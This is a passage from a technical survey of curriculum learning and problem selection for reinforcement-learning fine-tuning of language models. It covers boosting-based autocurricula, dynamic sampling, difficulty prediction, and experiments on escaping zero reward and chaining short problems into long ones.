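| Round | Weights | Errors of the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 32 problems equal | 8 of 32 | 24 solved, 8 not |
| 2 | 1/4 for each of the 24, 3/4 for each of the 8 | 6 of the 24 and 2 of the 8 | 18 solved twice, 12 once, 2 never |
| 3 | 1 for the 12 solved once, 0 for the rest | 3 of the 12 | The vote is right on 27 and wrong on 5 |

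In round 2, the problems that the first model missed carry half the total weight. In round 3, only the 12 problems on which the first two models disagree matter, because the vote on the others is already settled. Each of the three models is wrong on a quarter of its own training mix, but their majority vote misses only 5 of the 32 problems, compared with 8 for the first model alone.

The weights prevent two kinds of failure. If every round used the original mix, all three models could miss the same 8 problems. If round 2 used only the first model's 8 errors, the second model could solve 6 of them and fail on all of the other 24. The first two models would then disagree on 30 problems, and the third model's answers would decide the vote on those. If it got a quarter of them wrong, the vote would miss 9 or 10 problems, including the 2 that both earlier models missed, while the first model alone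 missed only 8.

### Why the errors shrink geometrically

The proof tracks a forecast of how many problems the final vote will get wrong, assuming each future model solves each problem with probability 3/4. Before round 1 in the example, the vote fails on each of the 32 problems with probability 5/32, so the forecast is 5 errors. After round 1, the vote fails on each of the 24 solved problems only if both later models fail, which has probability 1/16. It fails on each of the 8 unsolved problems unless both later models succeed, so its probability of failure there is 7/16. The forecast is still 24 · 1/16 + 8 · 7/16 = 5 errors.

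The weights keep the forecast from rising as long as each new model has a weighted error of at most a quarter, whichever problems it fails on. The final error is therefore at most the probability that a coin with a 3/4 chance of heads lands heads in no more than half of k tosses. This probability is below

(√3/2)^k, or about 0.87^k.

Each extra round multiplies this bound by the same factor, so about five more rounds halve it.

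In some rounds, the algorithm may find too few problems worth keeping to train a new model properly. This happens only when few votes are still in doubt, so even a useless model does little harm. The proof allows half of the permitted error to come from these rounds. When ε is 1%, the algorithm needs 23 rounds to bring the coin-tossing probability below the other half.

### What the theorems save

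Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the costs are:

| What the learner pays for | No curriculum | Autocurriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher demonstrations | d/ε | d |
| Rollouts, without a teacher | d · C_seq/ε | d · C_seq + d/ε |

Both approaches still need about d/ε problems to practise on. The number of demonstrations falls because each round trains on only about d problems, and the number of rounds grows like log(1/ε). Rajaraman and colleagues call this an exponential improvement.

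Without a teacher, AutoTune.RL uses fewer rollouts because it checks many problems but searches for solutions only to the few it keeps. Finding a correct solution takes about C_seq rollouts, while checking whether the earlier models already solve a problem takes one rollout from each. With d = 100, C_seq = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the formula for training without a curriculum gives 10 million rollouts. The formula for AutoTune.RL gives 110,000, of which 100,000 are for the search and 10,000 for the checks.

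A few demonstrations also make learning easier than it is from final answers alone. Rajaraman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in the worst case, learning from final answers alone takes about d · T/ε examples for responses of T tokens. Finding a good model from those examples is also computationally intractable. AutoTune needs only about d/ε problems, and each round uses only ordinary next-token training.

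### When the gain appears

The factor of 91 between 10 million and 110,000 depends on ignoring constants and logarithms. In the published bounds, training to an error of ε takes a number of problems proportional to ln(1/ε)/ε, which is 461 at ε = 0.01. Each round of AutoTune.RL trains to an error of 1/4, for which the formula gives 5.5, or 128 over 23 rounds. AutoTune.RL therefore reduces the amount of sampling from the base model by a factor of 3.6, instead of 100. At a permitted error of 10%, it more than doubles the amount of sampling. The amounts with and without AutoTune.RL are equal at an error of about 4%.

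The published algorithm uses more rounds than this. It sets k to 16 · ln(1/ε) times a large constant whose value the theorem does not specify. Even if that constant were 1, the algorithm would use 74 rounds at ε = 0.01, and almost all of the saving would disappear.

Checking also takes more computation than the term d/ε suggests. The proof requires a stock of problems about 8k^(3/2)/ε times as large as the set used in one round. At ε = 0.01, the stock is about 88,000 times as large, and each problem passes through an average of 11 earlier models. With the logarithm restored, the number of attempts is about 25,000 per problem. The next table gives both computational requirements of AutoTune.RL as percentages of the requirement without a curriculum, for C_seq = 1,000.

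| Permitted error | Rounds | Rollouts from the base model | Rollouts from the trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 217% | 8% |
| 1% | 23 | 28% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 39 | 3% | 119% |

At an error of 1%, the two parts together take about three quarters of the computation needed without a curriculum, and at 0.1% they take more than training without one. A large saving therefore requires both a small ε and a base model with poor coverage, so that searching for solutions takes much more computation than checking answers. With C_seq = 100,000, the total falls to about 28% of the computation needed without a curriculum at an error of 1%, and to about 4% at 0.1%.

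These figures compare upper bounds, and actual usage could be very different. AutoTune.RL stops checking as soon as a round has enough problems, so it may use far fewer rollouts than the bound allows. With a teacher, the checks don't use demonstrations, so only the base-model column applies. The number of demonstrations then falls to 28% at an error of 1% and to 3% at an error of 0.1%.

### Why a verifier changes the problem

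In active learning, a learner has many unlabelled examples and chooses which labels to request. Lower bounds show that, for some hypothesis classes, choosing carefully hardly helps. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of problem, and the answer is "yes" for all of them except one unknown type. A learner that can only request labels may need 99 of them to find the exception.

These lower bounds do not apply to AutoTune, because the verifier is a second source of information. The learner can answer "yes" to every type of problem, see which answer the verifier rejects, and ask the teacher for one demonstration. It still needs about 100 checks, but checking an answer usually takes much less work than writing a worked solution. The theorem therefore holds without the special conditions on the problems or the model class that active learning requires for similar savings.

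AutoTune's guarantee covers only final answers. The reduction in demonstrations disappears if the whole chain of thought must match the teacher's. Suppose the answer is "yes" for all 100 types, but the teacher reasons differently on one of them. A model that always uses the common reasoning passes every check of its final answers, so the learner must again collect demonstrations until one shows the exception. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations needed then returns to about d/ε.

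### Models that answer at random

Language models sample their tokens, so the assumption that they are deterministic fits poorly. Rajaraman and colleagues extend the theorem to stochastic models for training with a teacher, with log|Π| in place of d. The algorithm now samples several answers from each earlier model and counts a problem as solved if at least 90% of them are correct.

The guarantee becomes weaker: on all but a fraction ε of problems, the final system is right at least 60% of the time. The system answers with one of its k models, chosen at random. On those problems, more than three quarters of the models are right at least 80% of the time, which gives the system an accuracy of at least 0.75 · 0.8 = 0.6. Five attempts then include a correct answer at least about 99% of the time. If each problem has only one correct answer, a majority vote over 101 samples is right about 98% of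 the time.

Each round must also reach a lower error, 1/400 instead of 1/4. The published bound for stochastic models grows like ln(1/ε)/ε², so one round needs about 960,000 · log|Π| demonstrations, ignoring constant factors. By the same formula, ordinary fine-tuning to an error of 1% needs about 46,000 · log|Π|. For stochastic models, this analysis therefore shows a saving only when the target error is below 0.1%. The theorem about rollouts has no stochastic version.

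### From the theorem to a training run

In every round, AutoTune.RL finds the best model in Π for a fixed set of solutions, an exact search that no one can carry out for a large neural network. GRPO instead makes small updates to one network, and each update changes both the model's rollouts and which problems are difficult for it. Rajaraman and colleagues leave open the extension to this kind of online training.

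AutoTune.RL also returns a vote among k models instead of a single model. With 23 rounds, answering one question takes 23 responses, and the vote gives only an answer, with no chain of thought. As with SpannerSampling, the guarantee does not cover a single network trained to imitate the output.

The base model stays fixed throughout, so finding solutions takes as much computation in the last round as in the first. In practice, training usually samples from the latest model, which may have better coverage of the remaining problems but may also have lost some solutions as its outputs became less varied. Whether improving coverage can reduce the term d · C_seq is an open question. If the base model lacks coverage on a small share of problems, the error of the method without a curriculum rises roughly in proportion to that share. Those problems stay unsolved unless practice on easier ones can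 make them solvable.

### Dropping groups that teach nothing

The best-known practical method of selecting problems is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added to GRPO. The algorithm draws more problems than it needs, discards those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. On AIME 2024, other changes to GRPO had already raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 30% to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. Each step required more rollouts, but training needed fewer steps and took less time overall.

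Rajaraman and colleagues describe this as a heuristic version of AutoTune's filtering. The two methods agree on easy problems and differ on the hardest ones. AutoTune.RL searches at length for a correct solution to a problem that its models fail, while DAPO discards the problem if one group of rollouts contains no success. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) comes closer to AutoTune.RL by giving hard problems more rollouts. The cost rises quickly with difficulty. According to a formula in *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), sampling one problem until both a success and a failure appear takes an average of

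1/(p(1 − p)) − 1

rollouts, where p is the success rate. That is 3 at p = 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.01.

Discarding groups can take a lot of compute. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling generated up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. In one comparison, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling also held back further improvement after accuracy peaked around step 75.

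*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) offers a possible reason why dynamic sampling learns inefficiently from hard problems. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, only 6.8% of wrong rollouts share a group with a success. Discarding the groups with no success therefore makes the average penalty for a wrong rollout about 15 times larger, while the average reward for a correct one hardly changes. But the advantages in each remaining group still sum to zero, so the total push towards correct rollouts grows as much as the total push away from wrong ones.

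### Predicting which problems will help

Predicting which problems will produce mixed groups before generating any rollouts saves compute. In *ThinkPrior*, Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026) explain why a success rate near 50% is a natural target. If GRPO uses the sample standard deviation, the squared advantages in any mixed group of G rollouts sum to G − 1, regardless of how many rollouts are correct. By this measure, difficulty affects only how often a mixed group occurs. Groups of eight are mixed 99% of the time at a success rate of 50%, and 34% of the time at 5% or 95%.

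An estimated success rate of 50% can also mean that nobody knows how hard the problem is. If every success rate is equally plausible, the probability that a group contains both correct and incorrect responses is 78%, compared with 99% if the rate is known to be 50%. ThinkPrior therefore averages this probability over the possible success rates. It gets its first estimates from a smaller model, which attempts each problem 16 times, and updates them during training. Combined with DAPO, it reduced the number of rollouts per run from 8,256 to 7,381 (10.6%) with the same average accuracy on MATH500. The smaller model first had to generate 4,000 responses, so the method is most useful if several training runs can reuse those responses.

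In *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training*, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2025) train a second model to predict the main model's success rates as the main model changes. Their method, PCL, found problems of intermediate difficulty 12.1 times faster than rollouts did on MATH and 16.9 times faster on DeepScaleR, another set of mathematics problems. These speedups apply only to selecting problems, so the saving in total training time is smaller.

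Predictions from earlier rollouts become outdated as the model learns. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Train at the Moving Edge*, address this with a method called HIVE. It first uses past rewards and entropies to choose candidates, then measures how uncertain the current model is about the text of each problem and keeps the more uncertain half. The second check adds less than a second per training step. The researchers compared HIVE with PCL, with dynamic sampling, and with GRESO, which tends to skip problems whose past rollouts all earned the same reward. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

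| Method | Rollouts | Training time | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic sampling | 13.1 million | 198 hours | 57.8% |
| GRESO | 6.3 million | 112 hours | 58.6% |
| PCL | 6.3 million | 114 hours | 52.0% |
| HIVE | 3.9 million | 86 hours | 59.7% |

HIVE made training 2.3 times faster than dynamic sampling without reducing average accuracy. But on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it reduced training time by about 30% and average accuracy by 0.8 points. PCL did much worse in these experiments than in those by Gao and colleagues, so the ranking of these methods may depend on the training setup.

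Selection can also happen once, before training. In *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts*, Jiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) score each problem from the beginning of a single response. An earlier method that used complete responses needed 3.7 to 9.1 times as much compute to select problems. Their method had the highest average accuracy in three of six settings.

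### Does selection improve accuracy?

The benefits are smaller in comparisons that hold the rest of the training setup fixed. *DataFlex-RL* (2026) tested eight methods of selecting or reweighting problems on one base model, and none was clearly better than choosing problems uniformly at random. Their average scores differed by less than one point, whereas GRPO itself raised the score by 7.8 points.

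*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested training on problems with predicted success rates near 50%. At each step, a program used this rule to choose 8 of 24 candidate problems. This improved two of six models, and both gains held up in new runs. Choosing 8 of the same 24 at random gave no benefit, so the gains came from the prediction. Dynamic sampling did worse than ordinary GRPO when both could generate the same number of tokens.

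The set of available problems may explain some of this variation. *CircuitLens* (2026) found that its selection method improved accuracy by up to 2.9% over random choice on a varied set of 17,000 problems, but had no detectable effect on a narrow set of olympiad problems. The problems most useful for training a 7-billion-parameter model were too hard for one with 1.5 billion parameters.

Early gains can also disappear later in training. *Prompt replay* (2026) reused problems of medium difficulty, and the models improved faster at first. With heavy reuse, progress could level off sooner, and ordinary training eventually caught up. The theorem for training with a teacher instead predicts larger savings at higher target accuracies. The teacher supplies solutions to the remaining hard problems, so the curriculum can include them, whereas a method that favours medium difficulty tends to leave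 them out.

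## Can training on easier problems bring hard ones within reach?

Choosing well from a fixed set of problems doesn't help with the ones the model never solves. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that makes its own practice problems by cutting long problems into short ones. It proves that a base model that often solves the short problems can be the starting point for a system that reliably solves the long ones, even if the base model has practically no chance of sampling a complete solution to a long one. The proof relies on a verifier that can check unfinished solutions. In experiments with ordinary outcome rewards, adding easier problems has rescued training that began with no successes, but ordering the problems by difficulty has often made no difference.

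### How a long computation splits into short ones

The theory represents reasoning as the work of a semiautomaton, a machine that keeps a state and updates it by a fixed rule each time it reads an input. If s_t is the state after t inputs, w_t is the t-th input and π* is the rule, then

s_t = π*(s_{t−1}, w_t).

A running sum modulo 5 is a simple example. The state is a number from 0 to 4, and the rule adds the next input to the state and keeps the remainder after division by 5. From a starting state of 2, the inputs 3, 4, 1, 1, 0, 2 produce the states 0, 4, 0, 1, 1, 3. These states are the chain of thought, and the last one is the answer. The learner has to find the rule in a class Π of candidates.

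The first three inputs take the state from 2 to 0. The last three form a separate running-sum problem that starts at 0 and has the answer 3. The split works because the second half depends on the first only through the state 0, and because the rule is the same at every step. A model that solves short problems can therefore solve a long one by using each answer as the next starting state.

Matching text against a regular expression and computing a linear recurrence have the same structure. The number of states can be huge even when the rule is simple. For example, a linear recurrence on lists of ten numbers modulo 5 has almost 10 million states, but 200 coefficients determine its rule.

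### Coverage of short blocks

Suppose each problem has T steps, and we cut it into blocks of B steps. Block-level coverage requires the base model to do two things on every possible block:

- give the complete correct chain of states a probability of at least 1/C_seq(B), and
- reach the correct final state, by any route, with a probability of at least 1/C_ans(B).

The second requirement is easier to meet because a chain with errors can still end in the right state. For example, a model might get each step of a running sum right 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the four wrong states at random.

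| Block length | Complete chain correct | Final state correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 35% | 41% |
| 50 steps | 0.5% | 20% |

With only five possible answers, lucky guesses keep the last column from falling below 20%. In a problem with 10 million states, their effect would be negligible.

Now suppose a model writes a correct chain for each block half the time. It solves 50 blocks in a row with probability 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, so no realistic number of rollouts would include a complete solution. If a verifier could confirm each block's final state before the model moved on, each block would take two attempts on average, and the whole problem about 100. Rajaraman and colleagues call this procedure guess-and-check. It needs the verifier to solve training problems, and the learner still has to produce a model that works without one.

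### What composition costs

Composition means applying a model that handles short blocks to one block after another. If the model is wrong on 1/40 of blocks, averaged over ten positions, a run of ten blocks is wrong at most 10 · 1/40 = 1/4 of the time. The errors don't have to be independent. Every block starts from the correct state until the first mistake, so the probability of failure is at most the sum of the ten error rates. In general, an average error rate of 1/(4L) per block is enough to guarantee that a run of L blocks fails at most 1/4 of the time.

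Composition alone does not reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a teacher can reveal the state after any step, and each answer counts as one label. Let d again be the Natarajan dimension of Π. Ignoring constants and logarithms, learning to solve three quarters of 10,000-step problems takes about 4d complete chains, or 40,000 · d labels. With blocks of 100 steps, the permitted error per block is 1/400, so learning takes about 400 · d blocks with 100 labels each, which is also 40,000 · d labels.

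Boosting provides this accuracy with fewer labels. In AutoTune, Rajaraman and colleagues used it to select whole problems. Here it selects blocks, and each block model needs an error of only 1/4. Only the chosen blocks need a label at every step. Finding them takes labels at block boundaries, where the learner compares the models' answers with the correct states. Up to constants and logarithms, the total is

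d · (B + T/B).

For T = 10,000, this is smallest at B = 100, where it equals 200 · d, compared with 10,000 · d for complete chains.

### Finding the hard blocks

The blocks of 100 steps still need complete chains, so the next idea is to split them too. This only helps if finding hard blocks does not use up too many long problems. A standard method picks one random block from each problem and keeps it if it is hard. When one block in 100 is hard, the method wastes 99% of the problems, and each further level of splitting multiplies the waste.

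Inverted sampling instead tests every block in a problem first, then picks one at random from those that pass. A problem with a single hard block is therefore always useful. Taking at most one block per problem also keeps the training examples independent, since blocks from the same problem may resemble each other.

This procedure changes the mix of training blocks. Suppose there are 101 equally common problems with 100 blocks each. One problem consists entirely of blocks of a hard type A. Each of the others has one block of a hard type B and 99 easy blocks. Types A and B are equally common overall, but inverted sampling returns type A only once in 101 draws, so the models may never learn it. This causes few errors, because type A occurs in only one of the 101 problems. The proof sets such rare problems aside and counts them as errors. On the remaining problems, inverted sampling underrepresents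 hard blocks by at most logarithmic factors.

### Splitting all the way down

AutoLearn, the full algorithm for learning with a teacher, repeats the splitting until each block is a single step. At that point, training is ordinary next-token prediction. The models for single steps vote, and composition turns the result into a model for slightly longer blocks. That model takes part in another vote, and so on up to length T. Rajaraman and colleagues call this multiscale boosting. For a fixed accuracy, it requires about

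d · 2^Õ(√log T)

labels, where Õ hides smaller logarithmic factors. This grows more slowly than any power of T. Any method that trains on complete chains needs a number of labels proportional to d · T in the worst case.

With T = 65,536, for example, AutoLearn cuts each problem into 16 blocks of 4,096 steps, then cuts one of those into 16 blocks of 256, and reaches single steps after four levels. It uses about 4 · 16 = 64 labels per problem, compared with 65,536 for a complete chain. But each level increases the number of problems required. If each level multiplies it by more than about 5.7, AutoLearn needs more labels in total than complete chains. The published settings contain large unspecified constants, so the theorem describes how the number of labels needed grows for very long computations but does not guarantee a saving at a realistic length.

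Counting a distant state as only one label may also seem artificial, as Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge, because a teacher would normally work through all the earlier steps. Some rules allow a shortcut, though. For a running sum, a computer can add the inputs in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, reaching the state after t steps in about log₂ t parallel rounds.

For some classes of rules, a learner makes only a limited number of mistakes before it knows the rule, whatever order the examples come in. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that about log T labels per problem are enough for these classes. A binary search shows why this is plausible. If the model starts in the right state and ends in a wrong one, checking the middle state shows which half contains a step where the model goes from right to wrong. Repeating this check on the remaining half finds such a step in 16 checks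 when T = 65,536. It is not known whether about log T labels are enough for all learnable classes.

### Learning from a verifier instead of a teacher

AutoLearn.RL replaces the teacher with samples from the base model and a verifier. It uses a single level of splitting:

1. Find the correct state at every block boundary in a selection of long problems, by guess-and-check.
2. Use inverted sampling to pick blocks that the earlier block models tend to get wrong.
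3. Sample about C_seq(B) chains from the base model for each chosen block, keep those that end in the right state, and train a new block model to an error of at most 1/4.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, let the block models vote, and run the vote on all T/B blocks in turn. The result is wrong on at most a quarter of long problems.
5. Train several such systems, each on long problems that the earlier ones tend to fail, and let them vote.

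Without constants and logarithms, reaching an error of ε takes about d/ε problems and

d/ε + d · (T/B) · C_ans(B) + d · C_seq(B)

verifier calls. The first term is the price of final accuracy. The other two are a burn-in, which depends on coverage but hardly on ε. The second term is for finding boundary states, and the third is for training the block models. Generated states, which measure computation, follow the same pattern:

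d · T/ε + d · T · C_ans(B) + d · B · C_seq(B).

If d = 100, ε = 0.01, and the base model solves each of 50 blocks of 20 steps half the time, both coefficients are 2. The three terms for verifier calls are then 10,000, 10,000 and 200. Halving ε would double only the first term. If success on each block is independent, a complete solution sampled from the base model is correct with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so methods that sample complete solutions would need about 10¹⁵ samples on average to find a correct one.

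| Method | Verifier calls, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Complete solutions, no curriculum | about 10¹⁹ |
| Complete solutions, selecting hard problems (AutoTune.RL) | about 10¹⁷ |
| Short blocks (AutoLearn.RL) | about 20,000 |

The best block length balances the number of blocks against the difficulty of each. Suppose a model gets each of 1,000 steps right 90% of the time, and later steps never correct a wrong state. Guess-and-check then takes about 1,110 verifier calls on average with blocks of one step, 290 with blocks of ten, and 3,900 with blocks of 50.

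### In what sense does coverage expand?

Rajaraman and colleagues describe their result as coverage expansion. After step 4, the learner has a system that solves most long problems, so the rest of training works as if the base model had covered complete solutions well from the start. The base model never changes. As with AutoTune.RL, the final system is a set of models that vote, but here they also pass states from block to block.

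The result partly supports both sides of the sharpening debate. Each piece of reasoning used in training comes from the base model, which often produces it. But the base model would need about 10¹⁵ attempts to join 50 pieces correctly, so the long problems would count as newly solvable on any practical pass@k test.

### What the guarantee assumes

Foster and colleagues' lower bound on computation shows that, in general, no algorithm can avoid the need for good coverage of complete responses. AutoLearn.RL avoids this need under much stronger assumptions about the problem.

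The next state must depend only on the current state and the next input (the Markov property). The trained models must also have this property, but a transformer can use its whole history. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that a state may stand for a block of tokens, such as the contents of a fixed attention window. But a late step in a long proof may use any earlier result, so the state would have to contain every earlier result.

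The steps must also be deterministic. Composition extends to random steps, because the KL divergence over a long problem is at most the number of blocks times the average divergence per block. Boosting is harder to extend, because the learner would have to compare probability distributions to decide which blocks are hard, and it can't do that from sampled states alone.

The verifier must be able to check the state after any number of steps, whereas an answer key covers only the final state. This assumption may help most, because it replaces a single success that has a one in 10¹⁵ chance with 50 separate successes, each at even odds.

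Finally, the coverage condition applies to every possible block, including blocks that never occur in the training problems. Even among blocks that do occur, a small gap matters. If the base model can solve all but one in 1,000 blocks, about 5% of problems with 50 blocks contain one that it can't solve.

Tracing a computer program comes fairly close to these conditions. The variables' next values depend on their current values and the next instruction, and an interpreter can report the values at any point. Replaying a list of chess moves is similar. Competition mathematics is much further from them, because a solver has to choose the steps as well as carry them out. A proof assistant can check an unfinished formal proof, but a valid step may not help complete it.

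### Escaping zero reward

Testing whether easier problems can make harder ones learnable doesn't require splitting problems into blocks. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to find paths in star-shaped graphs. Each graph had ten branches of ten nodes, and the model had to write the path from the centre to a specified node at the end of one branch. It never found a correct path in training. Picking a branch at random and following it without a mistake would succeed a tenth of the time, so the model evidently couldn't reliably follow even one branch.

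A variant of GRPO learned nothing, as expected. Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed. Two of them score each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, which they estimate from extra rollouts. If all the extra rollouts fail, every score is zero. The third rewards the model when at least one of several attempts succeeds. Training with it became unstable, and the model began to repeat the same characters.

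Making half of the training graphs easier solved the problem without changing the algorithm, but only if the easier graphs required the same kind of search.

| Easier graphs added | Did the model learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No, it often explored only two branches |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No, it looked up the answer and never learned to backtrack |
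| All three kinds | Yes |

In the two failures, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved only the easier half. Another model solved about 65% of the hard graphs after training only on graphs with five branches of five nodes. These results come from one small model and one task, but they suggest that an easier problem helps only when it can't be solved by a shortcut that fails on the harder one.

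Partial credit can play the same role as easier problems. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) had a 4-billion-parameter model solve puzzles by writing small programs, in an unfamiliar language, that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The base model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts each. GRPO training that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress. Rewarding the share of test cases passed helped at first but stalled after about 100 steps, when the model still produced almost no complete solutions.

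Sun and colleagues then used this partially trained model as the starting point for training on complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to almost 100%. The model may still have had correct programs to learn from during the plateau. Each step used 768 rollouts, so even a success rate of 0.5% would provide about four correct programs per step.

Step-by-step rewards failed in the graph experiment because the methods derived them from rollouts that reached the end successfully. Partial credit worked here because a program can earn reward for passing some test cases even when the model has never written one that passes them all.

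### Chaining short problems into long ones

In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) built long problems by chaining word problems from GSM8K. The answer to one problem becomes a number in the next. For example, a wallet might cost ten times what someone earned in the previous problem. The verifier checks only the last answer. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for 200 steps on single problems, then 200 on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The table compares this curriculum with other training mixtures that used the same amount of computation.

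| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| All lengths, mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Increasing length | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% |

Each stage prepared the model for the next. Training on chains of up to three problems raised accuracy on chains of four from 6.7% to 15.6%. If every chain of four had the average success rate, the share of groups of eight rollouts with at least one success would rise from 43% to 74%. The final model also did better than the original on chains of six to eight, even with 128 attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems alone.

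The results also show where the semiautomaton model is too simple. If errors on the two problems were independent, 82.8% accuracy on single problems would mean 68.5% on chains of two, almost twice the actual 35.1%. A problem inside a chain is therefore harder than the same problem alone, perhaps because the language model has to keep track of earlier answers. Practice on single problems barely improved this skill.

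Motwani and colleagues use a simplified model of policy-gradient training to explain why gradually increasing chain length helps. In this model, the signal-to-noise ratio of a gradient estimate is proportional to the number of rollouts times the success rate. If a chain has ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, about one rollout in 1,000 succeeds. If earlier stages have raised accuracy on each of the first nine steps to 99% and the tenth is still at 50%, the success rate is about 46%. The batch size needed for a useful update therefore grows exponentially with length when training directly on long chains, but only linearly with a curriculum. The proof assumes that each position in the chain has its own parameters for the extra skill it requires and that the model doesn't forget earlier stages, neither of which is guaranteed in a real network.

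### Longer inputs without a verifier

A model can also extend its range by training on its own answers to slightly harder problems, but then its mistakes become training data. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 14 million parameters to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse order. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 problems one digit longer, then trained on its own answers. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

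The same method failed on harder tasks. When numbers were written with their digits in the usual order, accuracy on addition collapsed after a few rounds, because training on wrong labels made the model worse and it then produced even worse labels. Many wrong answers were too short, and discarding short answers was enough to keep accuracy above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits.

Multiplication needed smaller steps as well as filtering. A model trained on numbers of up to five digits did poorly when the next round went straight to multiplying two six-digit numbers, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. Without filtering, accuracy on two six-digit numbers was only 13.7% after seven rounds. The researchers then trained five models and kept a label only if at least four of them agreed on it. This raised the accuracy of the labels for five-digit by six-digit problems from 31%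 to 93.3%. Combining this agreement check with the length filter led to nearly perfect results on numbers of up to nine digits.

Agreement between models partly replaces the verifier here. This works when models that are wrong make different mistakes, but a mistake that most of them share would pass the filter and spread.

### When the order makes no difference

*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic test of ordering problems by difficulty, found no benefit. The study trained models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, using both GRPO and fine-tuning on worked solutions. It compared random order with several schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, and gave each the same number of updates. Neither accuracy nor response length differed consistently between them. In one arithmetic task, Llama-3.2-1B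 trained on problems of 1 to 5 steps. Its accuracy on 10-step problems rose from 5% to 60% with random order and to 63% with increasing difficulty.

The starting success rates help explain this. Before training, the same model already solved 39% of the 5-step problems, the hardest in its training set. In another task the figure was only 4%, but a group of eight rollouts would still contain a success 28% of the time if all the problems were equally hard. Random order also includes easy problems from the first update, so the model can improve on them and carry the skill over to harder ones. Mordig and colleagues' comparison therefore tests the effect of problem order, while the graph experiment tests the effect of including suitable easy problems at all. Prakash and Buvanesh's successful mixtures had no fixed order either.

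The chained word problems are still an exception, because training on progressively longer chains worked far better than training on a random mixture of the same lengths. But the mixture left the model much worse than before training, with accuracy on chains of two falling from 35.1% to 12.7%. A shortage of successes can't explain this drop, because the original model often solved the shorter chains. The mixed run may have been unstable, which would exaggerate the curriculum's advantage.

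## Does gradient training produce a curriculum by itself?

Random order may have worked as well as easy-to-hard order for Mordig and colleagues because a random mixture creates its own curriculum, in which progress on easy problems makes harder ones solvable. Researchers have proved versions of this for small transformers that are simple enough to analyse step by step. Nobody selects the problems in these proofs, unlike in the autocurriculum of Rajaraman and colleagues, but the training data must contain suitable easy problems or solutions. Other theorems cover training that is explicitly ordered from easy to hard.

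### How short problems unlock long ones

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model receives a starting state and L transitions to apply in order. The transitions form a group, so each one can be undone and any two combine into a single transition. The model writes the state after every step, and the verifier checks only the final state.

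The model is a one-layer transformer. Its attention layer looks up a transition in the prompt, and a feed-forward network applies that transition to the current state. The feed-forward network does this almost perfectly from the start, and training changes only the attention. The attention is initially spread evenly over the prompt, so the model has to learn which transition belongs to which step.

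This is harder with long problems because they contain more transitions to choose from. If a problem has L steps and the model weights the right transition w times as heavily as each of the others, the right one gets w/(w + L − 1) of the attention. With w = 5, that is 56% for a problem of five steps and 10% for one of 45.

Let Δ be the probability of the correct next state minus that of an unrelated state. Under conditions that keep distractions from the prompt small, Huang and colleagues prove that the gradient for problems of length L is proportional to

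Δ^L · (1 − Δ).

The first factor is tiny until single steps are reliable, and the second approaches zero once they are nearly perfect, so each length provides a strong signal only for a limited part of training.

A small example shows how one length takes over from another. In this transformer, an attention share of A gives the corresponding next state a weight of about d^(CA), where d is the number of states and C is a constant, while unrelated states have a weight of about 1. With d = 100 and C = 4, the formula gives these signals:

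| Weight w on the right transition | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0044 | 0.00002 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.023 | almost 0 |
| 20 | 0.00002 | 0.0021 | below 0.000001 |
| 40 | 0.000005 | 0.0001 | 0.0078 |

Training on the 5-step problems raises w until the 15-step problems become learnable, and training on the 15-step problems raises w until the 45-step problems become learnable. Without the 15-step problems, the signal at w = 20 would be about a hundred times weaker, and progress would nearly stop.

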